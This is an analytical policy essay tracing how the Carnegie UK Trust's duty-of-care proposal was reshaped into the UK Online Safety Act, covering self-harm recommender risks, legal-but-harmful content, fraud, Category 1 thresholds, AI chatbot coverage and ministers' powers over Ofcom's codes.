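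The enforceable duties for services that carry users' posts come in pairs. Section 9 requires a risk assessment for illegal content, and section 10 requires the company to act on it. Sections 11 and 12 do the same for content harmful to children, on services that children are likely to use. The safety duties in sections 10 and 12 require proportionate measures in the design or operation of the service, and cover how it is designed, operated and used as well as the content on it. Both also regulate content directly. Under section 10, for example, companies must have systems for swiftly taking down illegal content once they know of it.

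Under section 49, the law treats a company as having complied with a safety duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. A company may use other measures, but it then has to show that they meet the duty. Carnegie's bill had no such guarantee, so an operator that followed a code fully could still have breached the duty by ignoring an obvious danger that the code had missed.

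### Self-harm posts and a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old lingers over a few posts about self-harm, and the service's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next, starts to fill their feed with similar posts.

Carnegie's bill would have required the company to start with its recommender rather than by classifying posts. The company would have had to assess what the recommender does to people under 18, test it and reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. It might have given less weight to what a teenager had just watched, or limited how often one theme could recur. Ofcom would also have had to approve a code on "discovery and navigation", which covers this kind of sorting. The bill contained no guidance on the hardest question, which is how to treat a post by someone describing their recovery, since it may comfort some readers and distress others.

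Under the draft Bill of 2021, the company would first have to decide whether the posts counted as harmful to children. Using almost the same example, Carnegie UK Trust pointed out that one self-harm post might fall below the threshold, while a stream of them sent by the service's own systems could do real damage. The government partly answered this in its explanatory notes, where it accepted that content could be harmful because of how it reached a child, but the clauses themselves did not make that clear. The test also referred to a child "of ordinary sensibilities", although, as Livingstone told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, most of the evidence shows that the risk falls on people who are already vulnerable. If the posts met the test, the company would have to "mitigate and effectively manage" the risk.

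The Act is much stricter about the worst posts. Section 61 classes content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for deliberate self-injury as "primary priority content", and section 12 requires companies to use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it. Companies must also take account of their algorithms when they assess risk. A 15-year-old is better protected under the Act than under Carnegie's bill, because a company cannot argue about whether such posts are harmful enough to matter.

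A feed of bleak posts that never encourage self-harm is a harder case. Harm under section 234 includes cumulative harm, such as harm from content that an algorithm shows a person repeatedly, so the company may have to treat the feed as a risk and manage it. But under section 13, the stronger duty, to prevent children from encountering content or protect them from encountering it, applies only when the harm comes from the nature of the content and not from the fact of its dissemination. The case Perrin described, in which the harm comes from dissemination, is therefore covered only by the weaker duty to manage risk.

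Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect in July 2025. They recommend that services with a recommender system and a medium or high risk of primary priority content keep posts likely to be such content out of children's feeds. This is a design measure, since it changes what the recommender does and leaves the post online for adults. It still depends on software that can recognise a self-harm post, and on the service identifying which users are children.

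### Moderation or design

Woods and Walsh kept working on the regime through the Online Safety Act Network, and they have criticised Ofcom's codes for favouring moderation over design. The criticism is theirs, not Perrin's. It matters more because of section 49, which treats a company that takes every measure recommended in the codes as having met its safety duty. If a company's risk assessment found that a feature was dangerous but the codes recommended nothing about it, the company could comply while leaving the feature alone, and the honest risk assessment that Carnegie fought for would have changed nothing.

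Ofcom responds that these codes are first editions, which it will add to as evidence comes in. In June 2025 it consulted on further measures, including one that would keep potentially illegal posts out of recommendations until someone has reviewed them. The Act also gives Ofcom less freedom than its critics sometimes suggest. Schedule 4 requires the measures in a code to be clear, detailed, proportionate and technically feasible. It is easier to write such a measure for handling complaints than for designing a less harmful feed, because the right design change differs between services.

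The UK government had given a broader answer in 2022, arguing that all online activity "is facilitated by content" and that duties about content would therefore reach activity as well. This argument works for grooming, which takes place through messages, but works badly for features that keep a child scrolling through harmless videos late into the night. *The Online Safety Bill* had warned that addictive design as such did not seem to be covered. Parliament partly addressed this in section 11, which makes companies consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as videos that play automatically, and how that use affects the risk of harm.

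On paper, the Act is more systemic than the draft Bill, because companies have to examine their algorithms and features and Ofcom can penalise a poor assessment. Yet most of the duties start from a defined kind of content, and in practice a company has to do little about its design beyond what Ofcom has so far written into a code. Ofcom therefore does much of the work that Woods and Perrin wanted to give to the companies, which know their own systems far better. The pace of reform also depends on how fast Ofcom can gather evidence, consult and publish. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children in July 2025, 21 months after the Act was passed. Carnegie's bill would have put its duty into force at once, with the codes to follow.

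## Which harms and services are covered, and who controls the regulator

### Legal but harmful content

The Act protects adults much less than children. Section 184 makes it a crime to intentionally encourage serious self-harm, so companies must deal with posts that do so whatever the user's age. Many bleak or graphic posts about self-harm break no law but may still harm those who see them. The duty to protect children from this "legal but harmful" content does not extend to adults.

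Woods and Perrin did not limit their duty to crimes, and the White Paper also listed legal harms. The draft Bill kept a duty concerning adults, but only for Category 1 services, those that met set thresholds. The law firm Wiggin (2021) noted that, under clause 46, the duty applied where a company had reasonable grounds to believe that content posed a material risk to adults. Clause 11 required the company to state in its terms of service how it would deal with such content.

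Carnegie UK thought the clause 11 duty on content harmful to adults was too weak. In its September 2021 evidence to MPs, *DCMS Select Committee*, it objected that "dealt with" has no qualitative meaning, since a company can deal with racist abuse by deciding to leave it alone. The parallel duty on content harmful to children was firmer. The Joint Committee wanted to delete clause 11 and instead require companies to reduce foreseeable risks from a defined set of activities.

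Ministers kept the duty when they introduced the Bill in March 2022. Category 1 companies would have to assess the risks to adults, publish a summary and explain their policy on each priority type of harmful content. But ministers intended to name those types in regulations after the Bill passed, so MPs had to debate the duty without knowing what it covered. Perrin urged the government to put the list in a schedule to the Bill.

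He defended the principle on 7 June 2022, at a hearing recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). The MP Damian Green said many people were uneasy about a minister deciding that legal speech was harmful. Perrin replied that the idea was not new, returning to the 2019 comparison with broadcasting and adding that the film industry had had its own regulator since about 1913. Edina Harbinja, who had opposed the overarching duty the year before, rejected the comparison. She said broadcasters send material to an audience, whereas social media users talk to each other, and words that harm one person may not harm another. When Green asked whether Parliament should simply make harmful content illegal, she said yes.

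Harbinja's objection is sound, but her remedy also has drawbacks. A criminal offence restricts speech more severely than a duty to publish a policy, and companies would still have to guess which posts broke the law. Big Brother Watch, Article 19 and other free speech groups also objected to making companies judge what is illegal. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2022) quoted a letter in which they complained that the Bill made companies "act as private online police".

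Perrin, Woods and Akiwowo made a narrower defence in an open letter to Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, which Carnegie UK (2022) published on 23 November. They argued that the duties did not require companies to take down legal content, only to be clear about how they would treat it and to apply their rules consistently. They read the Bill accurately, as its list of options even included recommending the content. But Woods had told MPs in May that the list leaned too far towards removing content and restricting access to it. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022), she wanted more "friction", meaning small obstacles that slow the spread of a post, such as Twitter's prompt asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it.

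A week after the letter, ministers set out amendments that removed the duty. They argued mainly that the duty gave companies an incentive to take down lawful speech.

### Terms of service and user controls

The government replaced it with two sets of duties, again only for Category 1 services. Under the first, a company may remove users' content or ban them only where its terms of service or the law allow it, and it must run systems to remove anything its terms promise to remove. Under the second, it must offer adults tools that make them less likely to see certain content or that warn them about it. The tools cover incitement to hatred, abuse aimed at characteristics such as race, religion or sex, and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

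Carnegie UK's *Online Safety (recommitted clauses and schedules) Bill* (2022), submitted as evidence to MPs that December, gave limited praise to the terms of service duties because they concerned the quality of a company's systems, so one wrong decision would not put it in breach. But the duties covered only bans, removal and restriction, not changes to design, and the government had set no minimum content for the terms. Companies would have to enforce only what their terms promised, so a strict regulator might lead them to drop difficult subjects altogether. A former social media executive instead expected terms to become longer and more "lawyered". The government had published no modelling of either effect.

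Carnegie UK's biggest complaint was the loss of the adult risk assessment. Ministers had given no reason or evidence for removing it. A company would presumably still have to assess risk to show that its tools were effective, but users and charities would no longer see the result. The assessment had moved "from being explicit and public to implicit and private", if it survived at all. Carnegie UK wanted some form of it back, and suggested as a substitute that Ofcom publish an annual assessment of the threats that companies had not dealt with.

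It also called for companies to turn the tools on by default. A person with suicidal thoughts may be in no state to look for a setting, and an adult who dislikes the filter can easily switch it off. Perrin and Woods had proposed a default filter for threatening messages in Anna Turley's 2016 bill.

Parliament accepted part of what Carnegie UK wanted. Section 14 of the Act requires Category 1 services to assess how likely adults are to encounter the content that the tools cover, taking the services' algorithms into account. Section 15 requires these services to ask registered adults early on whether they want to use the tools, but does not require the tools to be on by default.

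On a Category 1 service, the 25-year-old gets a choice of settings, and if the company's terms ban posts that glorify self-harm, the company must enforce that ban. It has no duty to change a recommender system that keeps showing her legal but harmful posts, although it must know that this is happening. She loses real protection compared with the original proposal, which would have made the company responsible for the recommender itself. She loses less compared with the duty that ministers removed in 2022, because that duty also let a company decide to do nothing.

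### Fraud and elections

Carnegie UK had more success on fraud. The draft Bill covered scams in users' posts but not in paid advertisements, although the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the City of London Police all wanted them included. IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to Online Safety Bill* reported that the Joint Committee recommended adding paid advertisements, and ministers did so in March 2022. The Act's duties on fraudulent advertising bind only Category 1 services and the largest search engines. Carnegie UK had argued that they should bind every regulated company, because scams harm victims in the same way wherever they appear.

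It had much less success with harm to democracy, which had been on Woods and Perrin's original list. The draft Bill dealt with harm to individuals, and ministers rejected the Joint Committee's recommendations on disinformation. In May 2022 Perrin suggested a code under which large platforms would treat elections as high-risk events and publish a plan for each one, much as the BBC does every year. The Act doesn't require this. It covers foreign interference, because that is a crime, but places no general duty on companies to deal with disinformation. In July 2022 ministers had planned to include false health claims, such as advice to drink bleach to cure cancer, among the legal harms to adults. That December they left these claims off the list for user controls, and Carnegie UK could not see why.

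### Size and risk

The 25-year-old gets the user controls only if she is on a Category 1 service. Woods and Perrin had dropped their own size threshold before the White Paper, but under the draft Bill the extra duties would depend on a service's number of users and its functionality (what people can do on it). Ministers would set the thresholds later.

Carnegie UK's *Submission to Online Safety Bill Committee* (2022) called this "a major hole in a regime that aims to be based on risk". It accepted that very large size is a risk in itself and a convenient test for officials, but objected to the assumption that small services are safer. The Joint Committee had also opposed the categories.

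In May 2022, Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust told MPs about a gunman who had just killed ten people in Buffalo, New York. The gunman had written that a thread on 4chan, a small message board, restored his motivation whenever he had doubts. Stone warned that someone who wanted to spread such material could keep a platform just below the size threshold.

The government was slow to act on small, risky platforms. In *What's next?* (2022), Woods, Perrin and colleagues reported that the digital minister, Chris Philp, seemed ready to do so. Amendments that December let ministers consider other characteristics of a service and required Ofcom to keep a list of services close to the threshold. But a Category 1 service still had to meet at least one condition on user numbers. Jeremy Wright, who had launched the White Paper as culture secretary, told the Commons that a service "must still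 be big" to qualify.

In July 2023 the Lords passed an amendment from Baroness Morgan, another former culture secretary, that allowed a service to qualify for Category 1 by its size or its functionality. The government accepted the change, which let ministers include small services, but they chose not to. The regulations of February 2025 cover services that have a recommender system and more than 34 million monthly UK users. The threshold falls to 7 million if people can also forward or share each other's posts. The Act requires ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service, and they followed Ofcom's advice in setting the numbers.

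That is a reasonable way to find the services with the widest reach, but it can miss the most dangerous ones. A small forum full of posts about self-harm has no duty to offer adults any controls. Meanwhile, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought an unsuccessful court challenge in 2025 because it feared that the encyclopedia would be placed in Category 1.

### AI chatbots

In its evidence of September 2021, Carnegie UK claimed that focusing on outcomes made its approach "future-proof". By May 2022 it feared that the Bill's detail had weakened this advantage. Its example was the metaverse, where a sexual assault on an avatar might not fit any existing offence. AI chatbots have been a harder test, because the question is whether the Act applies to them at all.

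The Act covers search services, pornography providers and services on which users encounter each other's content. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom told chatbot companies that the Act covered sites where people create chatbots for others to use. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* that the Ofcom official Mark Bunting had since said the regulator treated chatbots "case by case". CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found the 2024 letter "notably more expansive" in tone than Ofcom's 2026 statement on the limits of the Act.

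That December, Ofcom published an explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). In *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the law firm RPC pointed out that a chatbot can fall outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, search the internet or generate pornography. The Act therefore did not protect people who discussed self-harm with such a chatbot, whether they were children or adults.

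The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised images of others. Ofcom could investigate X because it is a social network. It also opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind the chatbot service Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. But many standalone chatbots remained beyond Ofcom's powers. On 16 February the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, as described in Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It was likely to do this through regulations made under newly passed Acts, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

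Carnegie's general duty would probably have covered new harms better on the services within its scope, because its list of harms was open. If a social network had added a chatbot, the company would have had to assess it like any other feature. But Woods and Perrin wrote the duty for services on which people communicate with each other, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time fits that description badly. Perrin also told MPs in June 2022 that he was "nervous about extending the scope to the whole of the internet". Parliament would probably have had to amend his law to cover standalone chatbots too, though the amendment might have been simpler.

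### Ministers and Ofcom's codes

In 2019 Carnegie had objected to the Home Secretary's control over two of the codes. The draft Bill went further, allowing the culture secretary to issue guidance on how Ofcom did its work and to direct it to change any code to reflect government policy. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) observed in *Secretary of State's powers and the draft Online Safety Bill* that opposition to these powers was "a rare point of unity" between safety campaigners and the Bill's free speech critics. They accepted that ministers should set broad priorities every few years. The Joint Committee also recommended limiting the powers, but in the March 2022 Bill ministers only replaced "Government policy" with "reasons of public policy".

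At two hearings, Perrin criticised ministers' power over Ofcom's codes, which was in clause 40 of the Bill at the time. On 26 May he told the MPs examining the Bill that the power was "particularly egregious", because a minister could keep rejecting Ofcom's drafts until Ofcom produced one the minister liked. On 7 June he called this "infinite ping-pong" and argued that a code that Ofcom had rewritten on a minister's orders would be easier to challenge in court, because courts can overturn a regulator's decision if the process behind it was irrational. Ofcom would base its code on extensive research, and Perrin, who had once worked in the culture department, could not see how officials there could repeatedly improve on it.

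The committee's chair, Julian Knight, answered that ministers are elected and Ofcom's staff are not. Perrin cited a Council of Europe recommendation, which the UK had supported that April, that media governance should be "independent and impartial". This showed that ministers were being inconsistent, but it did not answer Knight's point about democracy. A better answer was already in the Bill, which would give Parliament its own say on the codes. The minister's private exchanges with Ofcom would take place before Parliament saw the codes.

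He also objected to two powers. One allowed ministers to give Ofcom detailed guidance on its work. The other let them direct Ofcom in "special circumstances" if they had reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to public health, public safety or national security. Perrin pointed out that the second power did not require an emergency, or even a serious threat, and suggested limiting it to national security.

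On 20 June he followed up his evidence with a letter to Knight, which the committee published on 28 June as *Letter from William Perrin OBE, Trustee, Carnegie UK* (2022). On 4 July the committee proposed removing the minister's power to direct or block codes before Parliament considered them. Knight, despite his questions in June, warned of a "backseat-driving Secretary of State", according to Wired-Gov's *MPs propose amendments to Online Safety Bill to ensure Ofcom independence* (2022). Perrin was one of many people pressing for this change. John Nicolson, who sat on both committees, said he had heard no witness defend the existing powers.

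Ministers gave several reasons for keeping their power over Ofcom's codes. Damian Collins, then the minister for the Bill, said a minister might find that Ofcom had given companies "too easy a ride". His successor, Paul Scully, argued that Ofcom might lack the information to judge matters such as national security. In July 2022 the government offered to restrict the power to exceptional circumstances and to a list of reasons, which still included economic policy and the burden on business. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called that offer "cosmetic and inadequate".

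Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a briefing for peers, supported Lord Stevenson's alternative. Ministers would write to Ofcom in public, and Ofcom would have to consider the letter but could disagree with it. The briefing noted that a minister and Ofcom had resolved the case of the broadcaster Russia Today through public letters. Stevenson's proposal would have met Scully's concern about information without giving ministers the final word. It would also have protected the codes from frequent changes of minister. In *It's (nearly) here* (2023), Woods, Perrin and Walsh counted eight Secretaries of State in the six years since the Green Paper.

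The government finally tabled its amendments in the summer of 2023. They removed public policy and economic reasons as grounds for directing Ofcom to change a code, and required ministers to publish a direction when they made it. In *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* (2023), Woods, Perrin and Walsh welcomed the change but still wanted the whole power removed. Under section 44 of the Act, ministers can direct Ofcom to change a draft code to comply with the UK's international obligations. For most codes, they can also do so for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. Ministers also kept the powers to issue guidance (section 176) and to act in special circumstances (section 175). Perrin and his allies had got the broadest ground for interfering with codes removed, but Ofcom is still less independent of ministers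 on online safety codes than on broadcast content.

Perrin was more positive when the Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. In a Carnegie UK statement, which the UK government quoted in its announcement, he said the Act would bring social media companies "in line with other industries". He credited a coalition of more than 50 charities and civil society organisations, and said that it was Woods's "innovative thinking that underpins this new approach". He added that it was "now up to Government to ensure the new regime delivers as intended". Carnegie UK ended its online safety programme that month, before any of the safety duties had taken effect.
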